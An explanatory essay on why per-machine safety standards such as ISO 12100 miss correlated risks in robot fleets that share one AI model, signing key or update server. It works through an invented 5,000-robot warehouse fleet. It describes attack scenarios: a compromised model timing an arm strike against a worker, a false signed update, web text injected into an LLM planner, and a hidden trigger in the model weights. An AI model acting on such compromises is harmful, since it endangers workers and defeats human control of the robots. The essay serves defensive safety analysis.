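# Safety requirements for robot fleets that one compromised AI model or update can command

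## Robot fleets and what can command them all

A robot fleet is a group of robots that take software, AI models or commands from a common source. The carts that deliver linen in one hospital can form a fleet, and so can several thousand driverless taxis in different cities. Much of a fleet's value comes from the common source, because an engineer can correct a fault once and every robot receives the correction.

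Machine safety practice developed around single machines, each in a known place behind a guard or a sensor that stops it when somebody comes near. The designer identifies the machine's hazards, estimates the risk from each and reduces it to a tolerable level. The international standard ISO 12100 sets out this per-machine risk assessment for one machine or one integrated installation, such as a welding cell. The method suits machines whose faults don't spread to others. In a fleet, one fault or one intruder can change thousands of machines in the same hour. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warned in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from hostile control. The extent of this risk depends on how a command reaches a robot's motors and who else can send one.

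### From the AI model to the motors

Suppose a wheeled warehouse robot with one arm has to fetch a box from a shelf. An AI model takes in the camera images and the instruction and outputs a motion, such as driving forward at a certain speed or moving the gripper to a certain point. Engineers often split the model into a slow part that interprets the scene and a fast part that generates movement. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of connected humanoid robots, gives the rates for two such designs. In Nvidia's GR00T N1, the part that handles images and language runs 10 times a second and the part that generates actions runs 120 times a second. Helix, from the robot maker Figure, pairs slow reasoning with a movement model that runs 200 times a second, and below that the joint control runs 1,000 times a second or more.

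The on-board controller, the robot's main computer, turns the motion into a target for each wheel and joint. It smooths the path, rejects positions the arm cannot reach and sends the motor drives a stream of targets for speed or torque. The drives then supply the current that moves the motors. Software on the main computer may also steer the robot around people. It may work well, but its failure rate may not have been established.

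Safety functions are those whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury to people, such as a monitored speed limit or a laser scanner that halts the robot when somebody steps in front of it. They run on a safety-rated controller, which is hardware and software built to a stated reliability and often separate from the main controller. The safety-rated controller only compares the measured speed with the limit, checks the scanner and the emergency stop button, and stops the motors if a reading is out of bounds. A command from the AI model can therefore move the robot only while the safety-rated controller leaves the drives switched on. But this controller checks only a few things that sensors can measure, so it would not stop a robot from carrying the wrong box to the wrong place at a permitted speed.

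A stop should bring the robot to a safe state, in which it endangers nobody. A wheeled robot on a level floor is usually safe standing still with its brakes on. A walking robot has to keep balancing even when the network is down, so switching it off does not put it in a safe state. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a late control update can also make it fall.

### Where the network connects

The fleet manager is the program that assigns jobs to robots and controls which robot may use an aisle. It runs on a server in the building or in a remote data centre. It sends goals, such as "go to shelf 14", to the top of the control chain, and the AI model and on-board controller work out how to get there.

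A cloud service may run AI models too large for the robot, store maps, collect logs or let a human operator help a stuck robot. In *Physical AI*, the Physical Intelligence Team of the Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) divides the computing among the device, the cloud and the "edge", a server close to the robots. Where each task can run depends largely on timing. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that planning, learning and model updates can tolerate the delay of communicating with an edge server, while balance and the robot's estimate of its own motion need fast computing on board. In such a design, a cloud service supplies goals or motions, and the robot controls its own motor currents.

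The update server holds new software and new model weights, the numbers set in training that determine a model's behaviour. The update channel consists of this server, the signing keys that let a robot check that an update comes from its maker, and the procedures for releasing updates. An update can replace the AI model and the on-board controller's program, and in some designs the software or settings of the safety-rated controller as well. A false update can therefore change how a robot responds to every later order, whereas a false order from the fleet manager sends it to the wrong shelf. Makers can contain a bad update with a staged rollout, releasing it to small groups of robots first and to the rest only after a waiting period.

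A shared element is anything whose compromise affects more than one robot. The model, the signing key and the servers are all shared elements, and a supplier can be one too.

### Fleets in 2026

Warehouses hold by far the most robots. Amazon delivered its millionth robot in June 2025, to a fulfilment centre in Japan, and its typical centre contains thousands. Most of these robots carry things. Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) recounts an interview with Scott Dresser, a vice president of Amazon's robotics business, according to which arms that can grasp an item or a parcel numbered only in the thousands in October 2026. Amazon expects to more than double the number of arms during 2026. People still work close to them. In early 2025 the picking arm Vulcan passed about 19% of its requests to human workers because it could not plan how to pick up the item.

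Amazon's robots already share some AI. DeepFleet, a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data for many uses), coordinates their movements, and Amazon credits it with a 10% gain in travel efficiency (TechRadar, *Amazon now has a million robots on its floors*). In June 2026 the company unveiled a mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts (BNN Bloomberg, *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push*, 2026). The fleet mixes several types of robot, from Hercules, which lifts up to 1,250 pounds (about 570 kilograms), to Proteus, which drives among people, so sharing some AI does not mean that one server can command all million robots. Amazon's public figures don't show how many of them a single model or update can reach.

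Robotaxis are far fewer, but the public record on them is better because companies that recall vehicles in the United States have to file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), with an intermediate goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In late November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

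All these cars take remote updates, and recall reports show how quickly a change can reach a whole fleet. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. That same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather-related operating limits for all 3,791 affected vehicles, across two hardware generations, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A later correction needed new driving software. Waymo began installing it on June 16 and had reached every vehicle capable of driverless operation thirteen days later, on June 29, as the company stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). This speed benefits passengers because a dangerous car can be fixed without waiting for a garage appointment. But a hostile change could spread the same way, and it could spread faster through maps and operating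 limits than through new software.

Production targets for humanoid robots are easier to find than counts of actual robots. Nguyen and colleagues note that Tesla is aiming for the capacity to produce up to 10 million of its Optimus robots. They expect a single factory to operate hundreds of humanoids and a service provider to manage many more across homes and workplaces. These fleets are meant to share skills from the start. In the example factory that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the robots receive new skills every night, and the survey lists the spread of unsafe knowledge through a whole fleet among the risks of networking.

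### Random failures, design errors and compromises

Robots go wrong for different reasons, and the reason largely determines how many go wrong together.

A random failure happens when a part wears out or breaks at an unpredictable time, such as when a speed sensor stops working or a relay's contacts weld shut. Engineers cannot predict which robot will fail next, but they can estimate the failure rate and fit a second sensor to take over from the first. The second sensor helps only if the two fail independently. If an overheated cabinet disables both, that is a common cause failure, in which several components fail from one cause.

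A design error is present in every copy of the software from the start, but it causes failures only in certain situations. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a freeway lane and entered active construction zones. Waymo found that its driving system gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company said that all 3,871 vehicles had the defect. Most of them drove correctly that day because they had not met the situation that exposes it. A second copy of the same software would not have caught the error, because it would have made the same mistake.

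A compromise is the loss of rightful control over software, a model or a command channel. An outside attacker, an insider or the AI system's own misbehaviour can cause it. A correlated compromise is one that changes the behaviour of many robots together. Security researchers have already found flaws that exposed whole fleets. The important difference from a design error is timing. A design error made seven cars go wrong on one day because they all happened to come upon roadworks, but an attacker can make every robot misbehave in the same minute, at the hour when most people are nearby. The hardware may pass all its self-tests during a compromise, and if the cause is a model that picked up unwanted behaviour in training, the update's digital signature will also be genuine.

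There is no sharp line between a design error and misbehaviour by an AI system. One practical test is whether the people in charge can still control the robots. Waymo was able to restrict freeway driving while its engineers looked for the cause. If an operator sends the same order during a compromise, the robots may not carry it out, or someone else may already be commanding them.

### Safety standards

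A safety standard is a published document that specifies how to make some kind of product safe, written by a committee of makers, users, testing bodies and public authorities. Compliance is usually voluntary, though laws and contracts often rely on these standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sorts its machinery safety standards into types.

- Type A standards give general principles for all machines. ISO 12100 is the type A standard for risk assessment.
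- Type B standards treat one topic across many machines. ISO 13849-1 covers the parts of control systems that carry out safety functions, and ISO 13850 covers emergency stops.
- Type C standards give detailed requirements for one kind of machine. ISO 10218 deals with industrial robots, and ISO 3691-4 with driverless industrial trucks.

In practice, a designer starts with the type C standard for the machine, because its committee has already worked through the machine's usual hazards. The type C standard refers to type B standards for matters such as the reliability of a stop function, and it prevails over type A and type B standards where they conflict with it. For hazards it does not cover, the designer goes back to ISO 12100. The designer of a wheeled robot with an arm has to do this often, because the robot combines a truck with an industrial robot, and an arm that swings out while the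 base is moving creates hazards that neither machine has alone.

ISO 13849-1 also supplies the usual measure of reliability, the performance level (PL), which grades how dependably a safety function works, from a (lowest) to e (highest). At PL d, a common grade for robots, the function may have between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million. A failure is dangerous if it would keep the function from acting when needed, whether or not anybody is hurt.

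### The example fleet

The fleet below is invented for the worked calculations, and its figures are round so that the arithmetic is easy to check. It has 5,000 robots, slightly more than Waymo's fleet had in November 2026 and far fewer than Amazon's.

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Robots | 5,000, each with wheels and one arm |
| Sites | 200 warehouses with 25 robots each |
| Running time per robot | 6,000 hours a year |
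| Running time of the fleet | 30 million robot-hours a year |
| Robots running at an average moment | about 3,400, or 17 per warehouse |
| AI model | the same in every robot |
| Updates | from one server, which the maker runs |

If the monitored speed limit on each robot only just meets PL d, it fails dangerously about once in a million hours. Over 30 million robot-hours a year, that comes to 30 failures across the fleet, or roughly one every seven years at a single warehouse. The fleet averages 30 / 8,760, or about 0.0034, failures per hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of two in the same hour is about 0.0034² / 2, or six in a million, which adds up to about 0.05 over the 8,760 hours of a year. Two robots anywhere in the fleet would therefore lose their speed limits within the same hour about once in twenty years.

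That figure holds only for parts that fail independently. A false update signed with the maker's key could reach all 5,000 robots in one night, including the roughly 1,600 standing idle, and no performance level measures the probability of that. A rule to prevent or limit it has to be a fleet-level requirement, meaning one that applies to the number of robots affected together or to whatever can command them together.

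## Assessing one robot with ISO 12100, and what that leaves out

The current edition of ISO 12100 dates from 2010. The second draft of its revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps the same procedure for assessing and reducing a machine's risks. The flowchart for reducing risk is unchanged, according to *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells risk assessment software. The draft contains more on software, AI and networks than the 2010 edition, so it is the fairer text for judging whether the method works for fleets.

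### The procedure on one robot

Suppose one robot in the example fleet lifts boxes of up to 15 kilograms off shelves and carries them along aisles where people also work. The designer first writes down its limits: what the robot is for, who will be near it, how much room it needs and how long it should last. Those people include trained pickers and technicians, but also visitors who know nothing about robots. The limits also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a picker reaching past the arm to save time. The ISO draft adds limits on cybersecurity, such as restricted data flow, and on AI, such as the type of training data. Under space limits, the designer records the arm's range of movement and the point where the robot connects to its power supply, but the draft has no matching entry for the point where it connects to a network.

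Next, the designer looks for hazards in every phase of the robot's life, from installation to scrapping, and in every task that people do around it. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the moving arm and its load. A picker standing within the arm's reach is in a hazardous situation. A hazardous event is one that can then cause harm, such as the arm swinging out when the picker expects it to stay still. The harm is the injury, perhaps a fractured skull. The same robot can also run over a foot, drop a box, tip over with its arm extended or start up while a technician has a hand in the gripper.

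The designer has to consider the robot when it malfunctions as well as when it works normally. The draft's causes of malfunction include broken components, damaged floors, software errors, a cybersecurity breach and "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI. That last phrase fits a model that keeps learning in the warehouse. If a model picked up unwanted behaviour in training and hasn't changed since, the designer would probably have to list that behaviour as a design error.

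Risk is the combination of how severe the harm would be and how probable it is. The probability depends on how much time people spend near the hazard, how often the hazardous event occurs and whether people can get out of the way. The designer estimates the risk separately for each hazardous situation and must consider the most severe harm that can realistically occur, even if it is improbable. ISO warns designers not to presume that a risk is low from a lack of accidents. That warning is useful when assessing compromises of an AI model or update, which have little accident history.

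The designer then evaluates the risk by deciding whether it is tolerable. The draft defines tolerable risk by what society currently accepts, with legal requirements as the minimum. A fast arm with no protection around it would fail this test, so the designer has to reduce the risk in three steps taken in a fixed order.

1. **Inherently safe design** removes the hazard or makes it smaller. Suppose the arm and a full box together act like a 20-kilogram mass. At 2 metres per second they carry 40 joules of energy, and at 1 metre per second only 10, because the energy grows with the square of the speed. The designer could choose a motor and gearbox that cannot move the arm faster than 1 metre per second, and round off the gripper's edges.
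2. **Safeguarding** protects people from what remains. A laser scanner can stop the arm when somebody comes within reach. An emergency stop button belongs to this step too, as a complementary measure.
3. **Information for use** tells the warehouse about the risks that are left, through instructions, warnings and advice on training. The designer may not use a warning in place of a scanner that would have been practicable.

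After each step, the designer evaluates the risk again and checks whether the measure has created a new hazard. For instance, if the scanner stops the robot abruptly, the box may slide out of the gripper.

ISO's reason for the order is that features built into the machine are likely to stay effective, whereas guards can fail, people can defeat them, and users may ignore instructions. The same reasoning applies to an attacker, who cannot replace the arm's gearbox over the network but may be able to change a speed limit stored in software.

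### How reliable the safeguard has to be

The scanner protects the picker only if the control system stops the arm. Designers usually use ISO 13849-1 to decide how reliable this stop function has to be. An annex contains a risk graph, a decision tree in which three two-way choices lead to the required performance level. The injury is either slight (normally reversible) or serious (normally permanent or fatal). Exposure to the hazard is either rare and short, or frequent or long. Avoiding the harm is either possible under certain conditions or scarcely possible.

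| Injury | Exposure | Avoidance | Required level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare | Possible | a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Slight | Rare | Scarcely possible | b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Slight | Frequent | Possible | b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Slight | Frequent | Scarcely possible | c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Serious | Rare | Possible | c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Serious | Rare | Scarcely possible | d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
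| Serious | Frequent | Possible | d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| Serious | Frequent | Scarcely possible | e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

The designer uses the graph as if the safety function did not exist, to find out how much depends on it. Without the scanner, the corner of a heavy box could permanently injure somebody's head or eye even at 1 metre per second, so the injury is serious. The annex recommends choosing frequent exposure if people enter the hazard zone more than once every 15 minutes. With an average of 17 robots running in the warehouse, a picker could easily pass one that often. Avoidance is possible because an arm that starts to swing from a metre away leaves about a second to step back. Serious injury, frequent exposure and possible avoidance together give PL d.

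This method is coarse, with only two choices at each branch. In the draft, ISO generally advises putting effort into reducing risk rather than estimating it with absolute precision. That is sensible for a single robot, because a designer unsure between two answers can take the stricter one and fit a slightly better scanner.

### When an attacker controls the arm

Now suppose an attacker has taken over the AI model and the on-board controller. The cameras the robot uses to find boxes also show the attacker where the picker is and which way they are facing. The arm doesn't have to move any faster. The attacker can wait until the picker crouches at a low shelf, facing away from the robot, and then swing the box. Avoidance is now scarcely possible, so the required level rises from PL d to PL e.

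An attack over the network belongs in an ISO 12100 risk assessment. Clause 4 of the draft excludes illegal misuse from the assessment's scope, but the next sentence requires designers to consider cyber threats that could affect safety.

The annex to ISO 13849-1 also allows the designer to lower the required level by one if there is good reason to think the hazardous event is improbable. A maker who believes attacks are rare could use this to return from PL e to PL d, which would cancel the attacker's effect on the required level. But the usual grounds for such a reduction are reliability data and the accident history of comparable machines. Neither gives the probability that somebody will steal a signing key next year, and a low past figure could become obsolete as soon as an attacker finds a new flaw.

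Even if the designer accepts PL e, it mostly adds protection against random failures. At the highest failure rate each level permits, dangerous failures of the stop function across the fleet would fall from 30 a year to three. Designers achieve this with duplicated channels and better self-tests, which catch broken parts, but a false program that the controller accepts as valid will run just as reliably on PL e hardware.

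A false update that reaches all 5,000 robots is also assessed at PL e, because the injury is serious, exposure is frequent and avoidance is scarcely possible. The risk graph has no branch for the number of robots and no level above e, and it classes both one death and fifty deaths as "serious". The assessment therefore rises from d to e whether the compromise affects one robot or the whole fleet.

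### One machine, one site, independent failures

The text of ISO 12100 is broader than an assessment of one machine, on one site, with failures that are independent of each other. Much of that narrowness comes from how makers use the standard.

ISO 12100 already applies to groups of machines, such as a welding cell or a packaging line. Its definition of machinery can include an assembly of machines "arranged and controlled to function as an integral whole" for the same purpose, and IBF Solutions does not list this definition among the revision's changes. The draft also has the designer consider the limits of "a series of machines in an integrated process", and it allows an assembly to have several emergency stop zones. Where zones meet, a function in one must not create a hazard in another that has stopped for an intervention.

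The definition doesn't mention a site either, and the draft has rules for people who control a machine remotely. But the rest of the method depends on location, because a hazard zone is a space in or around the machinery. The designer asks who can enter it, how often and for how long. The answers describe one aisle in one warehouse, and the procedure has no step for combining the answers from 200 warehouses.

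Independence is the weakest part of the claim. The draft defines common cause failures as failures of "multiple items" that would otherwise count as independent. To avoid them, ISO suggests using different designs or technologies for duplicated parts of a control system, so that electromagnetic interference, for example, does not disable both. Taken literally, "multiple items" could also mean 5,000 robots that fail because of the same update. But the clauses that apply the definition deal with redundancy inside a machine, as do the numerical methods for common causes.

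The treatment of severity looks more promising for fleets, because the designer can take into account harm to "several persons due to a single hazardous event". If the false update is the single event, its severity includes the injuries in all 200 warehouses and is very high. If each swing of an arm is a separate event, the phrase covers only people hit by the same swing. ISO defines a hazardous event as one that can cause harm, which would allow either reading. But elsewhere in the draft it describes a cybersecurity breach as a source that initiates hazardous events, in the plural. That wording favours the narrower reading, in which the breach is the cause and each strike is a separate event.

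ISO 12100 also counts only physical injury and damage to health as harm, which leaves out damage to property, domestic animals and the environment. An attacker who halted all 5,000 robots would cause great expense but perhaps no harm under this definition. According to a note in the draft, the process can work equally well for other kinds of damage, so a company could extend it.

In practice, a robot maker assesses one robot of a type and applies the result to every copy, and whoever installs the robots assesses the warehouse. This division made sense while the copies were not connected. A bad weld or a programming mistake could still affect thousands of machines, but the maker usually heard about the first accidents and could fix the other machines. An update channel removes the delay between the first accidents and the rest. No clause in the draft prevents a maker from considering this,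 but none clearly requires the maker to assess the fleet.

### Could the fleet count as one machine?

If a fleet under one AI were an assembly in ISO's sense, the fleet itself would need a risk assessment, with its own limits, hazards and stop zones. To count as an assembly, the machines have to serve the same purpose, and somebody has to have arranged and controlled them so that they work as an integral whole.

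There is a fairly good case for assessing the 25 robots in one warehouse as one machine. They fill the same orders, and the fleet manager controls which of them may enter an aisle. If it sends two robots into the same aisle from opposite ends, they could trap a picker between them, and an assessment of either robot alone might miss this. The draft already requires measures such as collision prevention where poor coordination between independently operated parts of a machine could create risks.

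The case for treating the 5,000 robots in 200 warehouses as one machine is much weaker. They have the same AI model and update server, but a robot in one city does not need a robot in another to finish its job. If one warehouse shuts down for a week, the others can carry on. A shared model doesn't by itself make two robots one machine, just as getting updates from the same maker doesn't make two office printers one printer.

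The answer could change if one AI model in a data centre assigned work across all 200 warehouses and moved stock between them, with every robot following the same plan. The robots would then have a common purpose and common control. Amazon's DeepFleet already coordinates the movements of robots, although this alone doesn't show that Amazon's warehouses form an integral whole. A fleet that isn't designed as an assembly may also behave like one during an attack, when a single person gives all the robots a common purpose, but the designer has to settle the limits of the machine long before then.

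Calling the fleet one machine would create its own problems. Its limits would change whenever a customer opened a warehouse, and ISO requires designers to update the information behind the assessment when a machine needs modification. The designer might be hard to identify, since ISO's use of the word can cover the maker, the integrator, the supplier and, after a safety-relevant change, even the user. The risk graph would also still lead to PL e, its highest level. It would be simpler to keep the robot as the machine and assess the shared model and update channel separately, because they can affect many machines.

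### The revision of ISO 12100

The revision has taken longer than ISO planned because two drafts met opposition. *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026), slides from the French labour ministry, records that the first draft failed the vote at CEN, the European standards organisation, and the second failed at both ISO and CEN. Voting ended on 8 March 2025 for the first draft, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *Safety of machinery*, and on 24 December 2025 for the second, according to a Serbian catalogue entry of the same title from ISS.

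France objected to the revision's rules for guarding moving transmission parts and to the term "tolerable risk". In its view, a manufacturer could use the new flowchart to justify leaving risks in a machine that further work would have reduced. The European Trade Union Confederation objected to the same term in *Revision of EN ISO 12100 'Safety of Machinery' Reaches Critical Stage*, because European machinery law refers to "residual risk" instead. Cybersecurity is not among the main objections, but the dispute over "tolerable risk" matters for fleets too, since people might tolerate a risk from one robot but not from 5,000 together.

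ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on a third draft on 20 July 2026, according to *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026), a notice from the Italian technical publisher Certifico. The ballot should have ended around 12 October, but ISO does not appear to have announced the result. A draft needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote, and the final draft must then pass another vote by the same margin, according to ISO's monthly update (2026). France had warned that it would vote against the third draft unless both of its points made progress. IBF Solutions found that the new text met the objection about guards but left the disputed flowchart unchanged. The 2010 edition will probably remain in force into 2027.

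The clauses on networks are new, and three parts of the October 2025 draft matter most for fleets.

ISO defines remote control as changing settings, or starting, stopping or modifying a machine's functions, from a place without a view of the hazard zones. Somebody has to give a manual command at the machine before remote control can begin. If that isn't feasible, the designer has to find another safe solution. Once somebody has selected local control, remote control may not override it. An emergency stop at the machine takes precedence over every remote command.

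Taken literally, the definition covers a fleet manager that sends robots to shelves from a data centre. An attacker on the fleet manager's server could then not move any robot that staff had switched to local control. This would protect a robot under repair but do little for the rest, because they would be in remote mode whenever they worked for the fleet manager. The third draft renames the concept "indirect control" and refers to a place from which "the operator" cannot see the controlled parts. A fleet manager is a program and may have no operator, so a maker could argue that the clause no longer applies to it.

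**Remote software updates** must not lead to a hazardous situation, and somebody has to validate any update that can affect safety. The machine must not accept changes to safety-related settings until somebody has confirmed that they are acceptable. The maker or user has to tell the people affected beforehand, and losing the connection during an update must not endanger anybody. ISO's examples of what could go wrong include an update that unlocks a guard that should be locked.

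These are good rules for a single robot, but the clause doesn't limit how many robots a maker may update at once or require a waiting period between groups. A maker could follow every rule and still update 5,000 robots in one night. It is also unclear when a new AI model "can impact safety". A maker who relies on the scanner to protect people might decide that the model has no effect on safety and skip the validation.

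For cybersecurity, the draft calls for layers of protection, such as controlled remote access, locked ports and network isolation. A fleet is hard to isolate because its robots need a common source of software or commands. IBF Solutions reports that the third draft adds multi-factor authentication, encryption, event logging and session time limits. These measures make a break-in less likely, and on an update server they would help every robot at once, but they don't limit how many robots an intruder could reach after getting in.

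The draft's definition of cybersecurity also leaves a gap. It covers measures against "unauthorized access or attack", which includes threats from outsiders and most insiders. If the AI system misbehaves while using valid credentials and an update the maker signed, there may be no unauthorised access and no attacker. The designer would have to deal with that case under the headings for AI or design errors.

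The October 2025 draft requires the designer to identify where safety functions are not separate from the machine's other functions, and how far somebody could gain access to them. IBF Solutions reports that the third draft omits this requirement. The omission is a step backward, because the requirement would have been among the most useful in the document for a fleet. The separation and accessibility of the safety functions largely determine whether an attacker who controls the AI model can also switch off the scanner.

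### "Does not introduce new hazards"

The clause on identifying hazards in the October 2025 draft states that a cybersecurity breach "does not introduce new hazards". The designer should treat a breach as a possible trigger for hazardous events. IBF Solutions confirms that the third draft keeps this note. For more information, it refers to ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2018), a technical report on IT security for machine makers.

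A robot maker could build a reassuring argument on this sentence:

1. A breach does not introduce new hazards.
2. The designer has already identified the robot's hazards and reduced the risk from each to a tolerable level.
3. So a breached robot presents only tolerable risks, and each robot is safe.
4. The fleet consists entirely of such robots, so the fleet is safe.

ISO does not draw this conclusion, and the note has a reasonable purpose. Hazards in ISO's sense are mostly physical, such as a heavy moving arm, a sharp edge or a live wire. An attacker can't make the arm heavier through software. If the designer has already listed an arm strike, one caused by a hack doesn't need a separate entry, and the designer can concentrate on how a breach might cause it.

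Even this starting point holds only within the limits the designer wrote down. An attacker might go beyond them by having the gripper pick up a knife or a bottle of solvent that nobody expected it to handle. Groups of robots add further exceptions because they can create hazards that a single robot can't, as when 17 robots block every exit of a warehouse during a fire. The draft requires designers to consider combinations of hazards, so an assessment of the whole warehouse could identify this one, though an assessment of one robot probably would not.

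The more serious mistake is to assume that the risks stay the same if the list of hazards does. Risk also depends on probability, and a breach can change every part of that even if it adds no hazards. An arm that would swing out by accident once in many years can now do so whenever the attacker likes, including at the busiest hour and when the picker has no chance to step back. The hazard is the same, but the risk graph now requires PL e instead of PL d. ISO's own note implies this difference, because a breach that sets off hazardous events makes them more probable.

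The designer's claim to have made each risk tolerable also depends on an unstated condition, that the safeguards work, and the designer may have tested them only with the intended software. If the attacker can't reach the scanner and its controller, the claim may still hold after the breach, at least for arm strikes. If the false update can also change the scanner's settings, the risk returns to its level before safeguarding. Whether a given safeguard still works after a breach depends on the robot's design, which the sentence about new hazards doesn't cover.

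Even if the risk from each robot is tolerable with the chance of a breach included, the fleet may still be unsafe. A comparison of two simplified fleets shows why. Each has 5,000 robots, and each robot has a 1-in-5,000 chance per year of seriously injuring somebody. In the first fleet, the injuries are independent. There is one a year on average, and the chance of ten or more in the same year is about one in nine million. In the second fleet, the only danger is a compromise that has a 1-in-5,000 chance of occurring each year and makes every robot injure somebody. The average is still one injury a year, but each year there are either no injuries or 5,000.

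An assessor who examined a single robot would record the same severity and probability for both fleets, and the average number of injuries is also the same. But ambulances and hospitals can treat one injured picker far better than thousands on the same day. The maker of the first fleet can also learn from an accident and correct the remaining robots, as Waymo did when it restricted freeway driving. In the second fleet, all 5,000 injuries could happen before anyone found the cause.

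## Listing what the robots in a fleet share

The individual robots in those two simplified fleets are equally dangerous, and the fleets differ only in whether one event can affect all the robots together. To find out which fleet a real one resembles, an assessor has to examine the models, keys, servers and people that the robots depend on. The assessor then lists the shared elements, with the number of robots that each can affect.

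### Building the list

Starting with a single robot is easiest. The assessor writes down everything the robot accepts from outside, such as software, model weights, maps, orders, settings and help from a remote operator, and traces each item to its origin. For example, an update comes from a server, but the robot installs it because it is signed with the maker's key, and it may contain a library that a supplier wrote. The server, the key and the library each go on the list of shared items if a second robot also depends on them.

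For each shared element, the assessor then asks how many robots one action through it can reach, whether that action can make them move, and whether it can change their safety settings.

An action means something like signing one file, releasing one update or logging in once. The count should include every robot that one stolen login or key gives access to, not only those that would respond to a single command, because a short program can send 5,000 separate commands almost as quickly as one.

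The question about motion covers indirect causes too. For example, Waymo changed where 3,791 cars would drive by changing their maps and operating limits. An element that can only stop robots also counts, because stopping does not put every robot in a safe state.

Safety settings include the monitored speed limit and the size of the area in which the laser scanner reacts to people. Whether anybody can change them remotely depends on how the maker connected the safety-rated controller to the rest of the robot. A warehouse operator often cannot find this out from the manual, so the cautious entry for remote changes is "yes" until the maker shows otherwise.

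Published research can help the assessor find forgotten items. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that run on foundation models. It groups what lies outside the robot into communication channels, cloud services, memory systems, telemetry (the data that robots send back), external tools and supply-chain components. Memory is probably the easiest to overlook because it looks like data rather than a means of control.

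In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) diagrammed how data moves through a ground robot that gets its plans from a large language model in the cloud. They marked six points where data enters or leaves a protected part of the system. At one of these points, the model's provider retrieves information from outside sources, so text from a website could influence a plan before it reaches the operator's server. The study covers one robot and excludes attacks on the model's supply chain. For a fleet, the assessor could reuse such a diagram and label each point with the number of robots that data passing through it could affect. If the models of all 5,000 robots consulted the same web page, that page would be a shared element, even though neither the maker nor the warehouses control it.

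### Methods from aviation and industrial security

Aircraft engineers have searched for shared causes of failure for decades. Their method, common cause analysis, is part of ARP4761A (2023), a guide to aircraft safety assessment from the engineering society SAE International. Engineers using it must check that systems are independent. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of both in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. If a bursting engine cuts the pipes of both systems once in 100 million hours, the chance is about 10⁻⁸, a hundred times higher. In 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 lost all three of its hydraulic systems in this way.

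The analysis has three parts:

- **Common mode analysis** takes each pair of failures that engineers have assumed to be independent and looks for something that could cause both, such as the same software or the same maintenance mistake.
- **Particular risks analysis** looks at events outside the systems, such as a fire, a bird strike or a burst tyre.
- **Zonal safety analysis** goes through the aircraft region by region to find equipment that could damage its neighbours.

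All three carry over to fleets. The claim to check is that robots in different warehouses fail independently, and a shared AI model is an obvious reason to doubt it. Particular risks would include theft of a signing key or a power cut like the one in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo cars stalled across the city. For a fleet, a "zone" could be an account with a cloud provider. If the maker keeps its signing key and update server in the same account, one stolen administrator password may be enough to compromise both.

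But ARP4761A is about one aircraft and about accidents. Aviation deals with deliberate interference in separate guidance.

IEC 62443-3-2 (2020), from the International Electrotechnical Commission, describes how to assess the security risks of industrial control systems, such as those in factories and power plants. The assessor first decides what belongs to the system, then divides it into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the communication channels between zones. After assessing the risks, the assessor gives each zone and conduit a target security level from 1 to 4, based on how skilled and well equipped an attacker it must withstand.

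This standard requires safety-related equipment to be in its own zone, separated physically or logically from everything else. If it can't be separated, the whole zone counts as safety-related. If a robot's main computer can write to its safety-rated controller without any barrier, the two are in the same zone, so the AI model is part of a safety-related zone.

The weak point for fleets is deciding what to include in the system. A warehouse owner would usually assess one site and treat the maker's update server as an outside connection. If 200 owners each did this correctly, each diagram would show 25 robots connected to the same server, but none would show that the server connects to 5,000 robots in total. Only the maker is in a position to draw a diagram of the whole fleet.

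### The list for the example fleet

In the example fleet, each warehouse has its own fleet manager on a server in the building. When a robot is stuck, the maker's staff can log in to it through a cloud service to help. Robots in the same warehouse send each other their positions by radio.

| Shared element | Robots within reach | Can it cause motion? | Can it alter safety settings? |
|---|---|---|---|
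| AI model | 5,000 | Yes | Only if it can write to the safety-rated controller |
| Signing key and update server together | 5,000 | Yes | Yes, if the safety-rated controller takes remote updates |
| Update server alone | 5,000 | Only with software the maker has already signed | Only with settings the maker has already signed |
| Supplier's software library | 5,000, once it is in an update | Yes | If the safety-rated controller uses it |
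| Remote-support login | 1 as intended, 5,000 if the cloud service doesn't check | Yes | Unknown until the maker answers |
| Fleet manager | 25 | Yes | No |
| Robot-to-robot radio | 25 | Yes, by reporting false positions | No, if robots accept only positions |

If training left a hidden trigger in the AI model's weights, all 5,000 robots would have it.

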